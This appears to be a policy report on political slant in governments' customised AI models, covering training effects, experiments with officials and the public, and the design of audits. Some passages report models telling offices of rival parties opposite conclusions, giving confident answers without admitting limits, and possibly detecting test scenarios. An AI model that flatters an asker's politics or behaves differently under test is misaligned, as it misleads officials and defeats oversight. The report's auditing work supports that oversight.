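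Just 200 answers about economics can change a model's views on crime, while 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely reduce blackmail. This may be because a model picks up the kind of character its examples suggest. A free-market economist is a familiar character who probably has opinions about crime too, but an AI that doesn't blackmail anyone could be almost any character. Graham and colleagues saw some signs of this in their models' answers, though they consider the cause unknown. Whatever the cause, a ministry may give its model values it never meant to teach and fail to instil the ones it intended.

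### What a ministry can check and undo

The social affairs ministry might use the system prompt to make its model treat the higher pension age as settled. That instruction would be easy to find and delete, but it may have little effect on a briefing about disability benefits, which the developer's training and the base model's assumptions would still shape. Because prompts can also affect subjects they don't mention, the auditor should test the model as well as read its instructions.

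If the ministry fine-tunes the model on its own briefings, the change may reach further, but reading the briefings won't reveal how far. Graham and colleagues reviewed their training examples by hand and saw nothing objectionable. To find out, the ministry would have to compare the model before and after training, including on subjects unrelated to pensions. If a supplier tunes the model, as OpenAI was reportedly doing for the United Arab Emirates, the ministry would need access to the original model to make that comparison.

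As a quick check before any training, the ministry can put a few of the planned examples into a prompt and ask the model about crime, immigration and the environment. If its answers shift, fine-tuning will probably shift them further. If they don't, the ministry still has to test the finished model, because fine-tuning sometimes changes answers that prompting does not.

Looking inside the model could help in future. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internal patterns of two models. The method found patterns in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B linked to particular Chinese Communist Party narratives. Strengthening these patterns made the model produce the narratives in reply to "What's on your mind?" Weakening them had no clear effect, so the method can help find a slant but doesn't yet provide a way to remove it.

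A new minister can undo the fine-tuning completely by returning to the original model, if the ministry kept a copy. But officials would also lose the useful things the fine-tuned model had learned, such as the format of a parliamentary answer. Removing only the politics is much harder, as Ko's edited Qwen shows. The ministry could instead remove the old government's briefings from the training examples and fine-tune the original model again on the rest. If the supplier has withdrawn the original, the ministry will have to use a newer model, and the same examples may not teach it the same values.

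## Whether a model's slant reaches officials' work

Whose values a government's model carries matters much less if officials reliably catch its slant. A ministry's model could produce drafts slanted against a pension reform for years without affecting the reform, if officials corrected every draft. Redbox depended on its users to make these corrections.

There seems to be no finished experiment in which civil servants wrote policy papers with a deliberately slanted model. The evidence comes from public employees doing other tasks, and from members of the public who discussed politics with chatbots.

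### How public employees use a machine's advice

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed a negative prediction more readily if the teacher belonged to an often stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more careful.

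Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The officers' reliance on their own judgement is reassuring if the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it also suggests that officials who already favour a later pension age would accept a draft that leans the same way.

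Caseworkers did worse at catching a language model's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help clients apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked without a chatbot got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

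The most accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points. On a harder subset of questions, which people working alone got right 38% of the time, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions, and even with a perfect chatbot they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their opinion of a chatbot's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

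These caseworkers weren't government officials, and they had no manuals to consult and no superior checking their answers. But each question had one correct answer. A wrong answer is probably easier to notice than a briefing that puts the cost of pensions before the health of builders, because no manual gives the correct order for those.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports another experiment, in which generative AI raised the quality of staff's work by 17% on a task about documents but lowered it by 12% on a task about data. Staff who used it on the data task evidently didn't correct everything it got wrong.

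### The Pakistani judges

The best evidence against a large effect comes from working courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

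The researchers then compared about 4,000 judgments that participants wrote before and after the experiment began. A language model scored the wording of each from 0 to 3 for hostility to women and for favouring Islam. Access to JudgeGPT made no clear difference to either score. Courts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, and litigants didn't appeal more often.

Nobody had slanted JudgeGPT, however, and it drew on Pakistani statutes and rulings, so it may have had little slant to pass on. The judges also submitted the judgments themselves. About 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI anyway, which makes differences between the groups harder to detect. Among the specially trained judges, even the increase in AI-written text was statistically uncertain.

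The chat logs show where a slant could have entered the judges' work. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. About another fifth asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing which decision was right or writing the reasoning with little input from the judge.

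### Biased chatbots and political choices

Members of the public are easier to study than officials, because researchers can give them a biased model without affecting real government decisions. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and used hidden instructions to make GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed two obscure political topics with the model, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after talking to the model.

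The largest changes came when the model opposed the participant's party. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection. People who said they knew more than average about AI were less affected on a few of the measures.

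All three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but framed the choice differently. The conservative model's answers, for example, focused more on safety and security. An official could check every fact in such an answer without changing how it frames the choice.

Writing with a biased assistant can also change opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested text favoring one side. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues describe the wider research on such suggestions as mixed.

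In larger studies of persuasion, researchers usually tell the model to change people's minds, which a ministry's assistant has no reason to do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, using personal information about them, was more persuasive than human debaters. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025. Prompting and extra training made the models much more persuasive, while personal information added little. Answers full of factual claims were the most persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Officials often want a briefing full of facts, so the most persuasive style in the experiment would look normal in a ministry.

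### What carries over to a ministry

These effects probably wouldn't be the same size in officials' work. Fisher's participants discussed subjects they knew little about, exchanged about five messages with the model and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A pensions official, by contrast, has read the forecasts, has to defend the draft to a superior and may have to answer for it a year later. The model in the experiment was also old and had been explicitly instructed to take a side.

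The failure to notice framing seems more likely to carry over to officials. They too often work on unfamiliar subjects, especially after changing posts or when a minister wants a paper by the evening. Experience may not help much, since years in the job were only weakly related to how well the caseworkers in Gosciak's study did.

A model may also slant its answers towards the views of the person asking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial view. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, reports a test with two imaginary emails from the offices of German politicians, both asking what the evidence shows about regulating AI. The model told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right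 office that it favoured caution, with "medium confidence" each time. Other tests did not always produce such a reversal. When it does happen, each answer looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who compares the two would see the problem.

### Influence without persuasion

A model that summarises documents can affect a decision without changing anyone's opinion, because ministers and senior officials mostly read short versions of long documents, and whoever shortens them decides what is relevant. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study at a Canadian child welfare agency in which models could follow the themes of a case over time but couldn't correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals. They also did worse on complex cases. The caseworker who wrote the notes might notice that one was missing from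 a summary, but a manager who reads only the summary would have no reason to look for it.

The list of options in a briefing has a similar effect. If the model offers pension ages of 65, 66 and 67, then 66 looks moderate, but if it offers 66, 67 and 68, then 67 does. If the list leaves out higher contributions, that policy drops out of the discussion before the minister has considered it, though the minister still chooses freely among the remaining options.

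Governments also use models to sort the public's replies to consultations. Britain's Consult tool summarises and groups them, according to the Institute for Government. Suppose 10,000 people reply to a consultation on the pension age, and 6,000 say a later age is unfair to people in hard jobs. The model splits these replies into three groups of 2,000, for builders, nurses and cleaners, and puts the other 4,000 into one called "public finances", which then appears at the top of the list. Every reply is in a suitable group, but the summary hides the majority's main concern.

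Who sent a reply can also affect how a model rates it. Marsh describes a test in which a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university economics institute. The same argument got 0.58 when it came from a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power, because the model treated it as implausible that such a foundation would make the argument. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from a former opponent. A model that treated consultation replies this way might discount a trade union's reply if it unexpectedly supported a later pension age.

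The same slant can then appear in several departments. Marsh warns that officials who prompt a chatbot in similar ways may get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus. If the finance, health and social affairs ministries make the same argument because they all started from the same model's draft, their agreement may amount to little more than one independent judgement, though a minister would normally take it as three.

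### How a small slant could add up

The usage figures in this illustrative calculation are real, but the other numbers are invented. According to Marsh, in the summer of 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. That is 1.5 million messages in a year of 50 working weeks.

Suppose 2% of the messages produce a draft on a contested policy, or 30,000 drafts a year. Suppose also that the model leaves out a relevant objection to the government's policy in 10% of these drafts, or 3,000, and that officials notice and restore the objection four times out of five. The remaining 600 drafts go forward without it. At the same rate, if the model had 100,000 users, 10,000 such drafts would go forward each year.

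Officials who write without a model leave things out too. Suppose they also produced 600 incomplete drafts a year, but each omission was equally likely to help either side. The number of omissions helping each side would usually differ by less than 50, because the standard deviation of the difference is √600, or about 24. The shared model's 600 omissions all help the government's case, so the difference is 600.

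Real officials' biases cancel out less than the calculation assumes, because colleagues share training, habits and sometimes politics. Many of the 600 drafts would also have no effect on any decision. The calculation shows only that an error rate too low for any one official to notice can produce a consistent lean across a government.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Much of what officials ask a chatbot to do has no political content. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Over 70% of those who used generative AI wrote emails with it, but more than half also used it to read or edit documents, or to write or review reports, where a slant could matter. In a 14-week trial at the Australian Treasury, 218 staff used Microsoft's Copilot less than expected and found it helpful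 mainly for basic tasks, according to Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*. Trivial use lowers the share of risky drafts, but a government with enough users can still produce thousands of them.

Officials also use more than one model. In the European part of the survey, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Across the whole survey, ChatGPT was the most popular tool, followed by Copilot and Gemini. A slant that a ministry adds to its own assistant would therefore leave many drafts unaffected. The sample came from an online recruitment site and included many teachers and health workers, so policy officials may behave differently.

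Using several models helps less if they make the same mistake. Marsh recounts that after the United States announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula for fixing trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that it was very simplistic. Marsh acknowledges that nobody has shown that officials took the formula from a chatbot.

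Review by colleagues is probably the best protection. A pension briefing may pass through a team leader, the ministry's economists and the minister's office, and an economist is likely to notice that the university study is missing. In the illustration, a second reviewer who restored four-fifths of the missing objections would reduce the 600 incomplete drafts to 120. That assumes the reviewer knows things the first official didn't, and one who checks the draft by asking the same model would probably restore far fewer. Marsh notes that British guidance tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs" but assumes they can identify what the model contributed.

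### A field study that could settle the question

Two registered trials examine how AI affects officials' work, but neither tests for slant. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* (Leigh and Wong, 2024) describes a plan to measure Australian public servants' productivity on fictional tasks with and without AI. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka, due to end in January 2028, of whether an AI platform leads officials to use more evidence in policymaking. Officials could use more evidence and still take most of it from one side.

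A better study would compare two models that lean in different directions on the ministry's subjects. Ministries already choose between commercial models that differ, so researchers could randomly give some teams one such model, some teams another, and some teams neither. Everyone would know about the arrangement, because secretly slanting a minister's briefings would be indefensible. The researchers would assign whole teams because colleagues share drafts.

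The ministry would keep the model's draft, the official's version, the version the superior approved and a record of the minister's decision. Specialists who didn't know which model a team had used would check each version against a list of facts and options it should contain. The main result would be the share of the model's omissions that remained after each stage.

Existing measures of reliance on AI would help with some tasks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it. If an official first favours a pension age of 65, the model suggests 67 and the official settles on 65.5, the weight of advice is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. Both measures require a first answer, which an official who starts by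 asking the model for a draft may never have formed. Researchers would therefore need to ask some officials for their views beforehand.

The study would have to be large. If one model's omissions survived in 10% of final briefings and the other's in 20%, about 200 briefings per group would usually reveal the difference. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12% would take about 3,800 per group, and more if briefings from the same team resemble one another. One ministry might not write that many in a year, so several would have to take part.

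## What audits exist and what they leave untested

In an audit, someone able to report failure examines a deployed model or its records against a stated standard. Most existing checks meet only part of that definition. The City of Amsterdam compares models before its officials use them, and Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to describe their tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models for political content. The table lists these alongside the checks that suppliers and governments run on their own systems.

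| Check | Examiner | What the examiner sees | What the check covers | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's comparison | The city's researchers | Models with default instructions or none | Accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy, cost, openness about training data | A worse rating in a public overview |
| British transparency standard | The department that runs the tool | The whole system | A written description, with no required test | The policy names no penalty |
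| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | A US government agency | Models as their developers released them | Ability, security and, in 2025, Communist Party narratives | A published warning |
| US disclosures under M-26-04 | The vendor | The model and the vendor's own tests | Whatever the agency asks about | Loss of the contract, at worst |
| Chinese filing tests | The developer or a hired assessor | The model and its training data | 31 risks, some of them political | No filing |
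| Attempts to break GOV.UK Chat | The Government Digital Service and its testers | The whole system | Answers that are wrong, unsafe or political | Changes to the filters |
| Developers' paired prompts | The developer | The model, often without a customer's instructions | Even-handedness | Whatever the developer decides |

No row covers an adapted model doing officials' own political work, with an examiner who answers to neither the ministry nor its supplier.

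### Amsterdam's "Grip on LLMs"

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the city built a public overview of models for Dutch government work. The city first asked a board of nine internal advisers what mattered to them. The board included project managers, AI policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025, seven of the advisers rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the top mark and five gave it to factuality, while cost averaged 3.7. Political preference scored higher than knowledge of Dutch culture and knowledge of the city's own data, which came last.

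The team then interviewed 18 people who choose or use models, from data scientists to policymakers. Even the technical staff couldn't relate a benchmark score to their own work, and they said a list of raw scores would tempt them to pick whichever model came top. The overview therefore shows accuracy and honesty on a scale of one to five. Some teams also wanted more political guidance on which model to choose for sensitive projects, which treats the choice as something politicians should answer for.

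A survey of 429 users of the city's internal chatbot produced a different ranking, with quality and factuality far ahead and inclusion and sustainability scored much lower. Samson and colleagues suggest that users concentrate on finishing a task and may not know about the wider risks. The board's ranking may also reflect its membership, which included a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. The team used the survey mostly to confirm that it had missed nothing important, so it kept the board's priorities.

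The first version covers factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. Honesty was added after a discussion in which advisers agreed that a model may fail to answer as long as it admits its limits. To test honesty, the team had a range of models generate Dutch prompts from a few examples, then checked and corrected the prompts by hand. The final 530 prompts include questions that rest on a false premise or lack necessary information.

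None of the 31 models tested was best on every measure. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Newer models have since been released, but the gap between factuality and honesty matters to anyone who relies on a model for briefings. A model that is often accurate but rarely indicates when it lacks an answer may give a confident figure for the pension fund without any basis for it.

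The board considered political bias important but less urgent, and the team left it out along with violent language and Dutch culture. As evidence that such bias exists, Samson and colleagues cite research that placed ChatGPT closest to GroenLinks, a Dutch green party. They also welcome a new set of 2,701 parliamentary motions, with the votes of 15 parties, that could be used to measure political leanings. But they would like to know whether a model with a political lean frames policy documents differently or writes to citizens in a different tone, and votes on motions can't show that.

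Amsterdam could test for political bias by adapting one of its existing bias tests, in which a model makes hiring decisions while the tester varies the applicant's gender or name. The city already recognises political opinion as one of sixteen protected grounds, so a tester could add a line about the applicant volunteering for a political party and see whether the decision changes.

The team ran each model with its default system prompt or with none, and recommends using the comparison to draw up a shortlist. It would still not be an audit of any official's assistant, because it doesn't cover what the city later adds through a prompt or a document collection.

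### The British transparency standard

Central government departments in Britain must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). A department needs a record for a model that summarises replies to a public consultation, but not for officials' use of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise their meetings. Analytical models that support broad policy-making are usually outside the rule too.

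This makes sense for a standard designed around benefit scores and fraud checks, but it works badly for political slant. The standard covers a tool that ranks one roofer's claim, but probably not one that helps a minister set the retirement age for all roofers.

Departments can publish records voluntarily, and both versions of Redbox have one. The records have fields for suppliers, purpose, human review, training, data, model performance and risks, but none for political behaviour or the text of the system prompt. Under model performance, DBT gave the developer's published scores, such as 92.3% on school mathematics, and said it planned to add a further evaluation framework, such as the one from Britain's AI Security Institute. The records' description of Redbox as a very thin wrapper suggests that nobody wrote political instructions for it, but it isn't evidence of how the models behaved.

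Departments also write and approve their own records. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) estimates that a record takes three to five hours once the information is collected, and advises teams to get approval from senior leaders and the communications team. Where publication could harm security or a supplier's commercial interests, the department can replace details with a broad description. In rare cases it may publish nothing. Even without bad faith, a communications team has little reason to disclose that the ministry's assistant writes better for one party.

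The number of records has grown slowly. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 by January. The total had passed 50 by May, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). That month, the team behind the standard released a template better suited to models that departments buy already trained.

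National auditors have also had trouble finding out which AI systems governments use. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government and found only about 5% of them in the public register. For more than half, the organisations had not assessed the risks. Auditors need this kind of inventory before they can test the systems' political behaviour. Ombudsmen mostly act on complaints, so they may hear about a wrongly refused pension but not about a university study that a model left out of a briefing, because citizens never see the briefing.

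### One state tests another's models

The clearest case of a government testing models for political content concerns another country's models. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. That ratio can make the underlying rates sound higher than they were. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

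Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of these matches, so a ministry's audit has to use the language its officials write in.

These tests had the advantage of not needing the developer's cooperation, because the agency could download the models and run them on its own machines. But the agency chose to look only for Chinese narratives and used American models as the standard of comparison, so the tests couldn't detect a lean towards Washington's positions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The measurements may still be sound, but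 few people would accept a Chinese study of American models that a Chinese minister had introduced this way.

Political tests then disappeared from CAISI's published evaluations. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported on ability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on Chinese Communist Party narratives. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Party, asked Lutnick whether such tests would resume. He noted that the president's own AI plan had directed the agency to study the subject, and that the agency had lost two directors since April.

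In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Even excellent audits can go unread when the auditor's superiors decide when to publish them.

Private companies have done some of the auditing. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions in several languages and varied what it told each model about the user. It also gave them ordinary tasks that touched on politics. Ozerov (2026) reports in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government freely. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

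The scoring shows how hard it is to write a neutral answer key. An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with an official Chinese position, describes the government favourably by Western liberal standards, or sides with state authority on a question of values. A true statement that is also China's official position could therefore count as lean. This scoring is acceptable for measuring how close a model's answers are to Beijing's views, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

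### Access to prompts and chat logs

Auditors of a ministry's own assistant would want to see what officials ask it. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* obtained some of the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom-of-information request. Somebody then asked his department, DSIT, for four other ministers' AI prompts and the answers they received. The department confirmed that it held the material but refused to release it (DSIT, 2025). It called the request "vexatious", a legal term that can apply to a reasonable request if answering it would be too much work. Exempt passages were scattered through a large volume of text, and the department suggested asking for less.

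Departments told *New Scientist* that they kept no record of what officials typed into Redbox, so there might be no prompts to audit. The data protection specialist Jon Baines finds this surprising in Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). Baines notes that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before archiving, but thinks it would be good practice to keep those that helped to develop policy.

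DBT and DSIT started from the same Redbox code but made opposite choices about who could see users' interactions. DBT kept a copy of every interaction in a secure store, which data scientists, evaluators and some senior leaders could access if they had a valid reason. DSIT's store was closed even to administrators. An auditor could therefore have sampled real requests at DBT but not at DSIT.

Britain's information regulator, the ICO, has since settled in its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that freedom-of-information law covers both the prompts officials write for work and the answers they receive. If a tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. Officials should also move anything official into the ordinary records system. Authorities can't withhold an answer because it is inaccurate. But requests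 can't recover conversations that a tool has already deleted, and DSIT's refusal suggests that an authority may still reject a broad request because answering it would take too much work.

Freedom of information requests are a clumsy way to look for slant, because an auditor needs a random sample of routine prompts and a journalist will ask for the minister's most embarrassing ones. If logs are open, officials who expect to read their questions in a newspaper will also stop asking awkward ones, much as a Chinese official might avoid questions that an inspector could find in the log. An outside body could instead draw the sample, remove names and case details, and publish only the tasks it turns into tests.

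### An audit of the model officials use

A political audit of a state-customized model would begin on the day a version goes live, when the ministry gives the auditor the system prompt, the list of documents in the retrieval collection, the filter rules, any fine-tuning examples and the exact name of the base model. The ministry should publish the prompt if it can. Otherwise, the auditor holds it in escrow, sealed until an agreed event such as an election. The ministry also publishes a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word, so that anyone can confirm the files are unedited when the auditor later opens them. The fingerprint can't prove that the ministry ran the version it handed over, so the auditor also needs to inspect the live system without warning.

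The auditor takes test requests from the logs because questions like "is the retirement age fair?" are easy to write but officials rarely ask them. A sample from a social affairs ministry would contain requests for answers to parliamentary questions, summaries of consultations, letters and two-page briefings. The auditor writes a second version of each request, changing only the political side, and has specialists check the model's two drafts against a list of facts that both should contain.

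The auditor sends every request to the base model too. If the adapted model serves one side eight points better and the base model does the same, the slant came from the supplier. If the base model treats both sides equally, the ministry added the slant. Adaptation can also remove a slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. A model other developers derived from it acknowledged the evidence. Without the comparison, an auditor could blame the ministry for the supplier's slant or fail to credit it for removing one.

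Repeating all this after every update would be hard, because in 2025 DSIT typically released a new version of Redbox more than once a week. A realistic schedule has a short fixed test after each release and a full audit whenever the base model, the system prompt or the training examples change. The auditor should keep some requests secret, because a team that knows the whole test will end up tuning the model to pass it.

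If the model fails the test, the ministry also has to act, for example by going back to the previous version, or to the base model without adaptation, until it has fixed the fault. It should also tell officials which subjects were affected so that they can recheck recent drafts. The auditor would publish the result whether the model passed or failed, on a date set before the test began.

### Swapping the parties in power

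A civil service can prove that it serves any lawful government equally well only when the government changes. An auditor can test a model for this at any time by telling it that a different party has won, giving it the new minister's priorities and checking whether its work is as good as before.

A real change of government changes two things at once, the party in office and the policy it wants. A good test separates them. Suppose Party X wants to raise the pension age and Party Y wants to keep it. The auditor runs the same tasks under all four combinations, including the unlikely ones in which X keeps the age and Y raises it. These figures are invented:

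| Share of drafts that specialists accept | Government raises the age | Government keeps the age |
|---|---|---|
| Party X governs | 92% | 84% |
| Party Y governs | 90% | 82% |

When Party Y replaces Party X and cancels the reform, the share of acceptable drafts falls from 92% to 82%. Two of those ten percentage points depend on the party's name. The other eight come from the policy, so the model is worse at arguing for the present pension age whichever party asks. The ministry should therefore look for evidence missing from its documents before it looks for bias against Party Y.

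The auditor should run the test twice, once after the digital agency has made whatever changes it would make for new ministers, and once with the old prompt and documents still in place. An instruction to follow "announced government policy" would apply to the new government without being edited, but one that names the pension reform would give the new minister the defeated government's arguments on the first day.

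An audit should use real parties, because a model has learned nothing about invented ones and will probably treat them alike. But if the scenario names a winning party that didn't win the last election, the model may detect the mismatch and treat the task as a test. Setting the scenario after the next election makes it more believable.

### How many pairs a five-point difference needs

Take the simplest version of the test, in which specialists mark each draft as acceptable or not. Every task produces two drafts, one for a government of Party X and one for a government of Party Y. If both pass or both fail, the pair contributes nothing to the difference between the parties. Call the share of pairs in which only X's draft passes *b*, and the share in which only Y's passes *c*. The gap in service is *d* = *b* − *c*, and the number of pairs needed is roughly

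n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − d²) / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% for a model that treats the parties equally. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*. The middle term measures how much the results vary from one pair to the next.

Suppose only X's draft passes in 12.5% of pairs and only Y's passes in 7.5%, so the drafts get different marks in 20% of pairs and the gap is five points. The auditor then needs 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or 7.84 × 79, which is about 620 pairs (1,240 drafts). For a 90% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and needs about 830 pairs.

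The answer depends heavily on how often the two drafts get different marks, which the auditor can estimate from a small trial.

| Pairs with different marks | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 310 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 150 | 620 | 3,900 |
| 30% | 230 | 930 | 5,900 |

The 620 pairs must come from different tasks. If an auditor writes 62 tasks and words each one ten ways, the ten versions will tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the audit would need 3.7 times as many pairs, or about 2,300. A ministry that wants separate results for pensions, housing and disability benefits needs 620 pairs for each. If it tests twenty subjects, it should expect about one false alarm even if the model is perfectly fair.

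Testing whether the ministry's own changes caused a five-point gap takes more work, because the base model's results vary too. If the two models' results are unrelated, the auditor needs about 1,250 tasks with four drafts each, or 5,000 drafts. The auditor needs fewer tasks if both models tend to fail on the same ones, as they probably would.

The main expense is the specialists' time. If two people each spent ten minutes on each of the 1,240 drafts, they would need about 413 hours in total, or eleven weeks of work for one person. A ministry could do that once or twice a year. After each release, a second model could mark the drafts from the short test while people check a sample. With 150 pairs, the short test would usually catch a ten-point gap. If run weekly, it would also raise two or three false alarms a year, so after an alarm the ministry should run the full audit before withdrawing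 the model.

### Who could run it without an independent auditor

In most democracies, the national audit office is the natural choice to test the model. It reports to parliament and already has the right to see departments' papers, but it would need to hire or borrow people who can test models. In the United States, the recent contract clause assigns testing to the executive, but the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could repeat the tests.

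If the government and the opposition both distrust the auditor, they can share the work. Each supplies half of the tasks and nominates half of the specialists, and one specialist from each side marks every draft. Everyone receives the raw marks at the same time. This is slower, and the specialists will disagree about many drafts, but neither side can hide the result or claim that its opponents wrote the test.

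Governments could also audit each other's assistants. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Just Security counts ten governments that already share methods for testing models. A Dutch team could, for example, audit a Belgian ministry's assistant. The auditors would still depend on the government being audited for access to the live system, and they may not publish a bad result for fear of offending an ally.

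A ruling party or ruling family is unlikely to invite outside auditors, which leaves outsiders to test only what they can access. If the government builds on an open model, anyone can download that model and measure its leanings. The government's adapted version will share some of them. Officials could paste a published set of paired requests into their own assistant and compare the answers, but the logs would identify them, so nobody should encourage this where the punishment could be severe.

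Where the law doesn't allow an opposition, inspectors can't test whether the model serves government and opposition equally. The leadership's own inspectors could still usefully check whether the model describes failure as readily as success, using 620 reports on local schemes, half of them about schemes that failed. They would have to send the result to the leaders without first showing it to the officials who run the schemes.
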